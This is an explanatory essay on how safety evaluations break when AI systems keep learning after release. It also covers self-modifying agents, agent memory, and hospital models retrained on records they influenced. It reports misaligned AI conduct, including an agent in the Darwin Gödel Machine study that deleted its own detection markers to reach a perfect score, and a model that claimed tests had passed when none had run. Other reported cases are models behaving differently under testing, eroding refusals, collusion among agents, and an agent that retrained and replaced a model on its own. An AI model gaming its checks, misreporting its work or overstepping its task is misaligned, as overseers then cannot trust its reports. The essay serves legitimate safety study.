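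Cursor tests mainly for worse programming. Before a general-purpose model is released, a company or government institute also tests whether it will help with dangerous requests, and the results hold as long as the weights stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes such tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than elsewhere.

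Its refusals may also weaken. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal by saying they need the answer for their work, and 950 of them are telling the truth. If the model gives in, all 1,000 are satisfied, and the reactions of the 50 who lied don't reveal the harm. Training on satisfaction therefore teaches the model to give in to everyone.

Developers can choose safety training examples with the model's values in mind, but nobody selects live data that way. A model that learns on the job shifts toward whatever behavior is rewarded there. For example, a model rewarded for each insurance policy it sells may become more manipulative, even if nobody attacks it or intends the change.

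Models already show milder versions of these changes. Chan's 2025 conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, cites research in which further training on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety behaviour. The Mint column describes a model with one billion parameters that went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70 per cent of them by training on notes it had written for itself. Regulators who use size or training compute as a sign of danger could overlook a small model that improved this much after release.

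The column proposes that developers build safeguards that survive continual learning, and that whoever trains the model further be strictly liable for any harm. That liability would give customers a strong reason to test. But Trajectory's founders want doctors and lawyers without technical skills to improve their own models, and these customers may be unable to judge what an update has done.

Composer is easier to test than Oxford's imaginary assistant because its weights stay fixed between releases. Cursor can test the exact version it is about to serve, but only as much as five hours allow. Chan considers current safety evaluations too expensive to repeat continually, and imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

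### How models learn from their tests

Tests that need fewer resources could be run more often, but the model may then learn to pass them. Chan and the Oxford initiative raise this objection. If testers use the ordinary product, the system may log their conversations and train on them. Engineers may also turn failures into training examples, as the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends for repairing defences. And if a company releases only the checkpoints that pass a test, it selects for models that pass, even if the test never enters the training data.

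Shah and colleagues point out that when bad behaviour disappears after training against a judge, the model may have improved or may have learned to behave badly in ways the judge can't detect. They therefore advise using different techniques for training and for checking the result. They are less worried about selecting checkpoints, because they expect the effect to be minor and outweighed by the safety benefit.

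A simple calculation supports testing checkpoints before release when there is only one choice to make. Suppose 10 per cent of candidate checkpoints have a fault that the test detects and 1 per cent have a fault it misses. Rejecting those that fail reduces the share of faulty checkpoints from 11 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. In a cycle like Composer's, though, each version starts from the last, so a missed fault can persist. If each of 144 updates in a month had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting fault that the test couldn't detect, the chance of at least one such fault by the end of the month would be about 76 per cent, even though every checkpoint had passed. To detect such faults, the company would need a different test, run less often and kept out of release decisions until the end of the month.

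### Drift limits, logs and new evaluations

The Oxford initiative suggests that regulators could require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Measuring from a fixed version would also catch the kind of gradual drift that comparisons between successive releases of GPT-4o could miss.

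Choosing what to measure is harder. Limiting changes to the weights involves no test answers that a model could learn, but a small change in weights can alter behaviour considerably. Researchers have begun to certify how much the weights can change before a tested property could fail. Limiting changes in behaviour is more direct, but an average can hide the changes that matter. Suppose evaluators use 10,000 prompts, including 100 dangerous requests that the model refuses, and allow 1 per cent of the answers to change. The model could then comply with all 100 without exceeding the limit, so dangerous requests need a separate limit. The model could also learn the test, because if training penalises changes on known prompts, it can stay the same on those and change elsewhere. Evaluators could replace some of the prompts each time, as long as they also ran the new ones on a saved copy of the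 original version.

Update logs, another Oxford proposal, would record what the model learned from deployment. The objection applies least to them, because the model can't learn to optimise a record that is kept out of training. With a log, engineers could trace a fault to a particular period, restore the checkpoint from before that period and exclude the data that caused the fault. But a log of billions of tokens doesn't show what the next update will do, and it is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

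When a limit triggers a new evaluation, somebody has to decide whether the old safety claim still applies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, calls this decision "assurance renewal". It recommends first running an update in parallel with the live system or on a small share of use. If warning signs increase, the operator should freeze learning, restore a checkpoint, restrict what the system may do or ask a person to review it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* would apply stricter checks on updates to agents with powerful tools than to assistants that can only read, because every check also delays useful improvements. Freezing also prevents the model from learning from its evaluation while it is being tested, but the engineers must still keep the test conversations out of later training.

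### Invariance tests and live classifiers

Some tests don't require knowing the right answer. In an invariance test, which Chan calls metamorphic testing, engineers change a detail that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. The laws may be different in 2030, but the car should still obey them the same way day and night, so the test remains useful when the correct behaviour changes.

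Engineers can keep generating new pairs of situations, which makes the test harder for a model to memorise. If they train the model on its failures, however, it may become consistent only for the kinds of change they thought to try. A model can also pass the test while being consistently wrong, as a coding assistant would if it wrote malware whatever the variable names were.

Live classifiers examine a model's outputs while people use it, so their results don't go out of date as those of a pre-release test do. In a 2026 update of the talk, Chan adds that probes, which read a model's internal signals, perform about as well as classifiers built on language models and use a fraction of the compute. But a probe may become less accurate as the model's weights change, because it was trained on an earlier version. Chan says that neither invariance tests nor classifiers have yet been applied to continual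 learning, and that they are probably insufficient by themselves.

The objection is most serious for classifiers, because they run alongside the process that generates the training data. Suppose a classifier blocks a dangerous answer, the user complains, and the system counts the complaint as a negative reward. Training will then favour answers that the classifier doesn't block, including dangerous ones in different words. Discarding the blocked exchanges isn't a safe solution, because if blocked answers carry no penalty, the model can learn to avoid difficult tasks by giving them, as Cursor's model did with broken tool calls. A separate judge could score those exchanges for training, but the company would then need another technique to check the result if it followed the advice of Shah and colleagues.

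The Oxford initiative hopes that researchers will eventually check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal have survived an update. If they had identified 50 of these mechanisms, checking them would take much less work than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before behaviour changed. Current methods, however, describe a model that is not being updated. Training on the results would also teach the model to preserve whatever the check measures, which may not be the refusals themselves.

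### Predicting what a patch will break

When monitoring finds a fault, engineers have to repair it without causing another. Shah and colleagues say it would be valuable to be able to patch a finished model at very short notice and to rapidly predict the failures a patch might introduce. They present both as open problems.

They also suggest the slower alternative of repeating the later stages of training from an earlier checkpoint, or training the final model a little more on new data. Chan objects that this later training is a massive and expensive part of building a model, and that companies can't do it repeatedly. Both views could be right, depending on how often a company releases models. A company that releases one every few months can repeat the work, but one that releases every five hours cannot.

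For now, a team can attach a patch to a copy of the model and rerun its old tests. *Patching LLM Like Software* makes this fairly convenient because each of its safety patches is a separate 4.71-megabyte file, while the whole model is about 13 gigabytes. The team can then see whether a new patch has undone an earlier one, but not the effects that appear only once users respond.

The live model cannot learn from a prediction made before a patch is released. But if engineers keep revising the patch until the forecast is good, they may still end up with a patch whose forecast is wrong. They can guard against this by recording each forecast and comparing it with what the patch does after release.

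## Agents that change their own memory, tools and code

In the cases so far, people decided on the structural changes, or at least wrote the rules for them. Some agents built on language models now change themselves as they work, by storing advice for later tasks, writing new tools and, in some cases, editing the program that runs them. Storing advice is an ordinary learning update, while editing the program is a structural change. Either can affect which changes the agent makes next, so a forecast has to cover changes that nobody has proposed yet.

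### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. For real AI systems such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a short Python program that let it run commands and overwrite files. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent could edit the program. The system repeated this cycle 80 times:

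1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many children lowers it.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

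Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, and separately on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Tasks | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The first agent did equally well on the 50 Polyglot tasks and the full set, so the 50 were probably not unusually easy. But the best agent's lead shrank from 24 points to 16.5 on the full set. Some shrinkage was predictable, because the system chose that agent for its score on those 50 tasks, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. Most of the gain was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which that run had not used. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its program solved 59.5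 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the original program solved 19.0 per cent.

The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two changes, at iterations 4 and 56, that lowered the score. A reviewer who approved only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage at iteration 4. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier versions, so that the system always modified its latest working version, a bad change held back everything that followed. The archive reduces the need to predict a change's total effect, because the system can keep many versions and see how each turns out. This is acceptable when a bad version only fails some exercises, but it would be much less acceptable if each version had to serve customers for a month.

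Later systems are designed to estimate the long-run value of a change more directly. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. Other systems allow changes to more of what designers had kept fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited.

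### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also used their system on a fault in the agent. When its prompt grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated earlier tool calls would copy the markers too, so the detector searched the model's own text for them. On each of three tasks, an agent could score up to 1 for avoiding invented calls and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it should.

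After 150 iterations, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool output from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but without the markers the detector could not find them.

This agent disabled part of the system that measured it, whereas Cursor's Composer exploited its rewards through the way it worked. The change could also have spread to later agents, because the system favours high scorers as parents, and children inherit their parent's code. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when they didn't. Hiding it was not enough here because the detector relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. Anyone who reads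 the code change can easily see the deletion, but it can't be detected from the score.

### Notes from harmless tasks

Most agents that learn during use make smaller changes than rewriting their own code. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes on past tasks and add the three most relevant notes to the prompt for each new task. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Qwen3, without changing their weights. The agents took notes only on harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated housework. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and counted how many they carried out.

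With a fixed set of notes, every model became less safe on all three tests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for web agents, Claude's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 17 to 23 per cent and GPT-4o's from 37 to 50 per cent. Claude's rise alone could be chance, but chance could not explain a rise in all 21 comparisons.

The notes also made the prompt longer, which can change a model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the notes with about the same length of extra detail in the general instructions. The table shows the share of BrowserART tasks that agents carried out when they accumulated notes as they worked.

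| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the change, so the content of the notes must explain most of it. A note about a task that went well describes how to get something done, but seldom when to stop. In the simulated household, agents that retrieved seven or nine notes did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three.

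Part of the increase reflects greater skill rather than greater willingness to act unsafely. Annotators examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 39 per cent of these cases for Claude in the household tests, the agent had been safe only because its answer was wrongly formatted and its plan didn't run, and the notes corrected the format. This explained between 0 and 17 per cent of cases in the web tests.

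In the longest experiment, which ran for more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on another test rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call this a monotonic decline in safety, but with 657 test cases, each measurement has a standard error of about 2 points. The result is better evidence that safety didn't recover than that it kept getting worse.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B take notes during three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of these requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. The experiment did not control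 for prompt length, but the control used by Zhao and colleagues makes length an unlikely explanation for so large a drop. An engineer could use either study to predict the direction of the change, but not its size.

### Habits learned on easy problems

Success on ordinary tasks can also weaken habits unrelated to refusing requests. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematics problems and a choice between answering directly and using a coding tool. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, and agents lost 0.2 for answering directly or 0.7 for using the tool. Because using the tool loses 0.5 more, it increases the expected reward on a hard problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points. On an easy problem it has to raise the chance by 42 percentage points,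 which is impossible if the agent is already right most of the time. Agents therefore learn from easy problems to avoid the tool.

The weights stayed fixed, and the agents' prompts included their record of past choices and rewards. Two of the models had extra training in using the tool, one with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows their results on hard problems before and after five rounds of easy ones.

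| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Tool use clearly fell, but the effect on accuracy is less certain. Every figure is a multiple of 1/157, which suggests 157 test problems and a standard error of about 4 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the specially trained models ended up worse than the ordinary Qwen3, but gaps of 1 and 5 points are too small to establish that. The table also has no run with an equally long but neutral history. The researchers describe the result as a loss of alignment, although the agents lost a useful working habit. The result still shows that five rounds of experience can undo a habit that took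 separate training to instil.

### When experience rewards the wrong thing

In other experiments, the experience was misleading. Shao and colleagues wrote records for 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had previously earned good results, and gave them to seven models. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took an action that harmed the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. None of the models did anything unsafe without the records, so the records caused the harm. But because the researchers wrote the records for this purpose, the 60 per cent figure doesn't indicate how often such harm would happen in practice.

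A simulated customer-service agent learned a bad habit on its own while handling 100 rounds of requests. The researchers tested it on ten questions after every tenth round. Its safety was stable through round 50 and collapsed at round 60. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse.

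Han and colleagues studied how a rewarded violation spreads through a group. In each of three rounds, eight agents based on Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude, and all of them saw everyone's choices and results. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, each colluder lost 20 per cent, while the others kept what they had. Ignoring compounding, colluding is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time. The middle column below gives the point at which colluding becomes worthwhile, assuming the other seven agents choose independently.

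| Colluders needed | Collusion pays if each other agent colludes with a probability above | Collusion over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell, often to almost none |
| 8 | 91% | Fell, often to almost none |

When four colluders were needed, 76.8 per cent of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO, but both rates then rose. The calculation in the table puts the GRPO group's starting rate almost exactly at the tipping point, where a few chance choices in the first round could decide the outcome. In one such group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The agents may not reason as the calculation assumes, but it shows why training that keeps collusion low under one rule can fail under another.

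Training held up better in a third test, where some agents bargained to raise a number and others to lower it. Over six rounds, untrained Qwen3-4B agents increasingly acted against their assigned side, while those trained with DPO rarely did so in any round. This result counts against the broader claim that experience quickly erodes alignment.

Zhao and colleagues mixed notes from 50 harmful tasks into an agent's memory of harmless ones. When the notes recorded successful harmful actions, the agent kept becoming less safe. When some or all of the notes recorded refusals, the agent carried out far fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones.

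### Refusals lost through training or redesign

A misleading note in an agent's memory doesn't change the underlying model's training, so deleting the note restores the agent's earlier behavior. But when an agent retrains its own weights, it can lose that earlier training. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. Four models based on Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, all became less safe, as did a larger Llama model trained on planning tasks it had created. SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing links it had previously avoided.

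The self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so this looks like catastrophic forgetting. The decline was also gradual. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every ten, they saw a steady fall, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent. They compared each model only with itself before training, so the results can't show whether training on self-made problems is worse than other further training. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-made training.

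Refusals can also fall sharply when neither weights nor memory change. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the sequence of steps that made a Qwen2.5 agent best at coding. In the sequence it selected, the agent made three separate attempts at each task and picked the best. Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of requests fulfilled rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of refusal, and the agent always picked an answer over a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did. The probability of that is 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, which is close to the measured figure. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the match is partly luck, but an engineer could have used this calculation to predict most of the fall before running the new sequence.

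### Can small edits add up to unacceptable drift?

Each step in these experiments looked harmless. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the typical danger of agents that modify themselves is that small, reasonable updates accumulate into "a behavioral trajectory that was never explicitly authorized".

Tallam distinguishes five layers of an agent: its original training, its later safety training, a written description of its own character, its memory, and any changes it makes to its weights during use. People can easily read and restore the written description. They can also read the agent's memories, but they can't tell how strongly a memory will influence a decision, and they can hardly interpret weights. The layers affect one another. If an agent edits its description to value speed, it will pay attention to different things and store different memories, which remain after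 the description is restored. Tallam calls this a ratchet and concludes that reviewers should work at the pace of the deepest layer that is changing rather than the one that is easiest to read.

To test the ratchet, Tallam gave an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini a cautious self-description, changed it to a decisive one, and let the agent accumulate memories of users who preferred quick, confident answers. Tallam then restored the cautious description. A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas.

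| Condition | Decisiveness score | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Decisive description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Cautious description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The edit raised decisiveness by 5 points, and 3.4 of them remained after the cautious description was restored, a ratio of 0.68. But the experiment had no control agent that kept the cautious description throughout while gathering the same memories. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, because its users had asked for that. The experiment therefore shows that memories can affect an agent's behavior more than its written description does, but not that the temporary edit had a lasting effect.

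Tallam's second experiment used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten dilemmas and measured numerically how far each answer's meaning had shifted. After the description was restored, 78 to 80 per cent of the shift remained. The memories were now 50 fixed questions and answers about software, so users' preferences could not explain the result. But as Tallam acknowledges, almost any addition to a prompt can change an answer, and the experiment had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. It also compared each original answer with itself, which gives a difference of zero, so it doesn't show how much two ordinary answers would differ.

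Neither experiment tests the main claim, because each used a single edit rather than a series. The steady decline that Shao and colleagues measured over 200 training steps supports the claim better. The refund case is evidence against it, because a single experience did the damage.

### Comparing the agent with a fixed baseline

Tallam measures drift as the distance between an agent's states at two times. If the earlier state is a fixed baseline, this is the same comparison as in the Oxford initiative's drift limits.

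The main advantage of comparing each version with a fixed baseline is that it can detect small declines once they have added up. Suppose an agent refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and each edit lowers that by half a percentage point. The difference between two tests of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a reviewer who compares each version with the last can't reliably tell the drop from noise. After 20 edits the agent refuses 80 per cent, which is 10 points below the baseline and more than six times the standard error for that comparison.

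For an agent whose weights don't change, such a baseline is easy to get. Engineers can measure the total effect of the agent's notes so far by giving it the same requests with and without them, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the agent edits its own program, they also need a saved copy of the original.

The method shows that an agent has changed but not which edit was responsible, so engineers still need a record of the edits. It also flags improvements along with faults, and once people have approved enough improvements they will want a new baseline, which allows slow drift to start again. Tests at long intervals would catch the refund habit only after customers had exploited it. Most importantly, the agent must not be able to alter the test. Otherwise it can cheat and appear to improve on its original version, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it got a perfect score.

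### Tracing an update through existing work

A baseline test also leaves out work that is already under way. In *Work Agents*, a survey published in October, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that agents increasingly take on work that lasts days and spans several stages. They want agents to learn from experience without disrupting that work, and they analyse it by the files, records and earlier actions each decision depends on. Engineers can apply the same analysis to an update by listing the unfinished tasks, stored files and other tools that rely on the part about to change, and checking each one before switching versions.

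Suppose an agent is preparing a company's accounts with a currency converter it wrote. The converter rounds every entry. After 600 of 1,000 entries, the agent writes a better version that rounds only the total. Each version would pass a test on its own, but accounts that mix them may not add up. Tracing which entries depend on the converter shows that the agent should either finish with the old version or redo the 600 entries with the new one.

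Tracing is also useful when an agent reuses a tool for a new purpose. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and telephone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. In their tests of eight models on 25 pairs of similar tasks, an average of 65.5 per cent of agents' second tasks involved an unsafe tool or an unsafe use of one. Their table has no results for agents without an earlier tool, so some of these faults might have occurred anyway.

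An agent can itself depend on the component it changes. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the AI security company Irregular, reported that a coding agent on a routine maintenance task had, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model used by both the application and future copies of the agent.

Tracing works only for recorded dependencies. A file may include the name of the tool that produced it, but the record of a decision seldom shows which memories influenced it. To check whether a particular memory did, engineers would have to repeat the decision without it. Tracing makes the estimate of an update's direct effect more complete, but it covers only existing work, not the notes, tools and tasks that the updated agent will later produce.

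## Hospital prediction models retrained on the records they influence

Hospital prediction models can affect the medical records on which engineers later retrain them. Suppose a model warns that a patient with falling blood pressure and failing kidneys is likely to die. Staff watch her more closely and change her treatment, and she recovers. Her record now shows dangerous signs followed by a good outcome, and it may not mention the warning. When engineers retrain the model, it learns from her record that these signs are fairly harmless. After enough such records, it may stop warning staff about patients with these signs.

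Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never retraining, because patients and treatments change. Retraining is the usual remedy when a model no longer fits its patients. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off.

### Simulated use in intensive care

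In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated how much damage this could do. They used data from 130,000 patients in the Beth Israel Deaconess (Boston) and Mount Sinai (New York) hospital systems. The models used vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details from a 12-hour period to predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

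The researchers used records of real patients and simulated the models' influence by changing the recorded outcomes. They mainly varied the share of correct warnings that led staff to prevent the outcome, from 5 to 75 per cent. At 5 per cent, they changed one in 20 correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They also assumed that staff relaxed when the model gave no warning, and that 1 per cent of the patients it had correctly judged safe came to harm as a result.

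They simulated three situations:

- Engineers retrain a mortality model repeatedly. The researchers split the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, altered the outcomes in the next to imitate its use, and retrained it.
- A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then develops a new mortality model from the resulting records.
- A hospital uses both models at once, and acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition before anyone acts on the other. Here the setting was the share of correct warnings that changed a patient's care, whatever the result.

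In the first two situations, they set each model's threshold so that it caught 90 per cent of deaths. The damage therefore appears mainly as lower specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model correctly gives no warning. In the third, they measured effective accuracy, the share of predictions that were both right and still valid. The table gives the setting in brackets.

| Situation | Measure | No influence | Low influence | High influence |
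|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model, after one retraining | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 (5%) | – |
| Mortality model, average over all retrainings | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 (5%) | 0.41 (50%) |
| New mortality model, after use of a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (5%) | 0.54 (50%) |
| Kidney model, used with a mortality model | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 (10%) | 0.33 (75%) |
| Mortality model, used with a kidney model | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 (10%) | 0.35 (75%) |

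ACP Internist reports relative losses of 9 to 39 per cent in specificity after one retraining, 8 to 15 per cent for the new mortality model, and 1 to 28 per cent in effective accuracy when both models are in use. A fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 raises false warnings from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The altered records make dangerous and harmless signs harder to tell apart, so the model has to warn about more survivors to keep catching 90 per cent of deaths. Most of the loss came in the first one or two retrainings, and performance then roughly levelled off.

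The damage is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, but the study's main figures also include the effects of neglect, so they don't show how much harm the prevented deaths do by themselves. If 10 per cent of patients die, 1,000 admissions include 100 deaths. The model catches 90, and at the lowest setting staff prevent four or five of them. Neglect alters about as many records, since the model correctly passes over roughly 400 patients who would otherwise survive, and 1 per cent of them, about four, die. These patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90 per cent of deaths has to start warning about people who look healthy. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining is harmful even with little or no neglect.

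### How one model damages another

The damage to the new mortality model is the hardest to foresee because nobody has built that model yet. Its training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. A warning that prevents the injury can also prevent the death. The kidney model turned 18 deaths into survivals at its lowest setting and 185 at 50 per cent. Even the 18, fewer than 2 per cent of all the deaths, were enough to lower the new model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.58.

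A team that monitored only the kidney model would not have seen this loss. The team building the mortality model would have had no earlier version to compare it with, and might have concluded that death was hard to predict. The losses can also add up, because death may follow sepsis or pneumonia as well as kidney injury, and a hospital may have a model for each. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem, in which a new risk score will give miscalibrated risks if it replaces one that already prompts staff to intervene.

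Before introducing a model, a hospital could list every other model that learns from outcomes the new one might prevent. Xu and colleagues propose tracing dependencies in a similar way for agents.

When both models were in use together, 141 of the 23,053 mortality predictions became invalid if staff acted on 10 per cent of correct warnings, and 6,962 if they acted on 75 per cent. But the simulation counted a prediction as invalid whenever staff had acted on the other model first, even if the prediction would still have come true, so these figures are better read as counts of predictions that need recalculating. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in a patient's care, though they note that collecting fresh data each time is expensive.

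### Wrong warnings that come true

A wrong warning can also change the record. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. The doctor trusts the prediction and provides palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The record appears to confirm the prediction, so retraining on it makes similar warnings more likely.

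The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care patients from the Boston hospital. Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years, but with the loop it did worse.

The loop was also easy to miss because hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen survivor. Over 50 updates the AUC stayed level while the rate of false warnings kept rising from 20 per cent. The model still ranked patients in almost the same order, but the cutoff for a warning moved towards healthier patients.

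The best way to retrain depended on why the data were changing. Earlier research had found that refitting on the past year's data worked best after the hospital changed its record system. When the feedback loop was changing the data, refitting this way was among the worst methods, while keeping the original training data slowed the rise in false warnings. The loop was also considerably weaker when doctors doubted the model's predictions.

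In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for settings that would keep working well over many updates. When they chose the warning threshold with the best initial score on a common measure, the model gave false warnings for 19 per cent of survivors. A threshold with a slightly lower initial score reduced this to 9 per cent and gave better long-term results. They therefore recommend simulating several updates before choosing a threshold. They also note that a silent trial, in which the model runs but staff don't see its predictions, can't reveal the problem.

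These simulations mostly assume the worst case, in which every false warning comes true. Doctors are unlikely to give palliative care to a fifth of the patients who would have survived, so the simulations don't predict how fast the decline would be on a real ward.

### Evidence from real hospitals

No hospital appears to have published evidence that a live model became worse after retraining because of its own influence. The closest study concerns CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used staff surveys and patients' charts to follow 100 consecutive alerts. Among their later simulations, the one in which alerts prevented 10 per cent of bad outcomes came closest to what they had observed.

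They then simulated retraining. Each round reduced the AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses accumulated. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the mortality model lost 9.5 per cent of its AUC in one round, although staff prevented only half as large a share of outcomes as in the Toronto simulation. The Toronto figure is probably the better guide for a similar ward, because the team based the simulation's settings on observed alerts. But it comes from a poster about one hospital, and one member of the team also led the two studies of wrong warnings, so it isn't fully independent of them.

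Routine hospital records can show the effects of successful treatment. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to test how well single measurements predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin, which falls during a haemorrhage, did no better than chance, while age did far better. They argue that low haemoglobin looks harmless because doctors treat it. This is plausible, but the test had no untreated patients for comparison, so haemoglobin may simply be a poor predictor over such a short period.

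Hospitals also seldom publish the figures that would reveal a decline in a model's accuracy. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of sepsis models in use, found that most studies did not report how accurate the model was after its introduction. Of the three that did, two reported marked declines and one reported an improvement. Accuracy may decline because the model is failing or because its warnings are saving people.

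### When repeated retraining settles down

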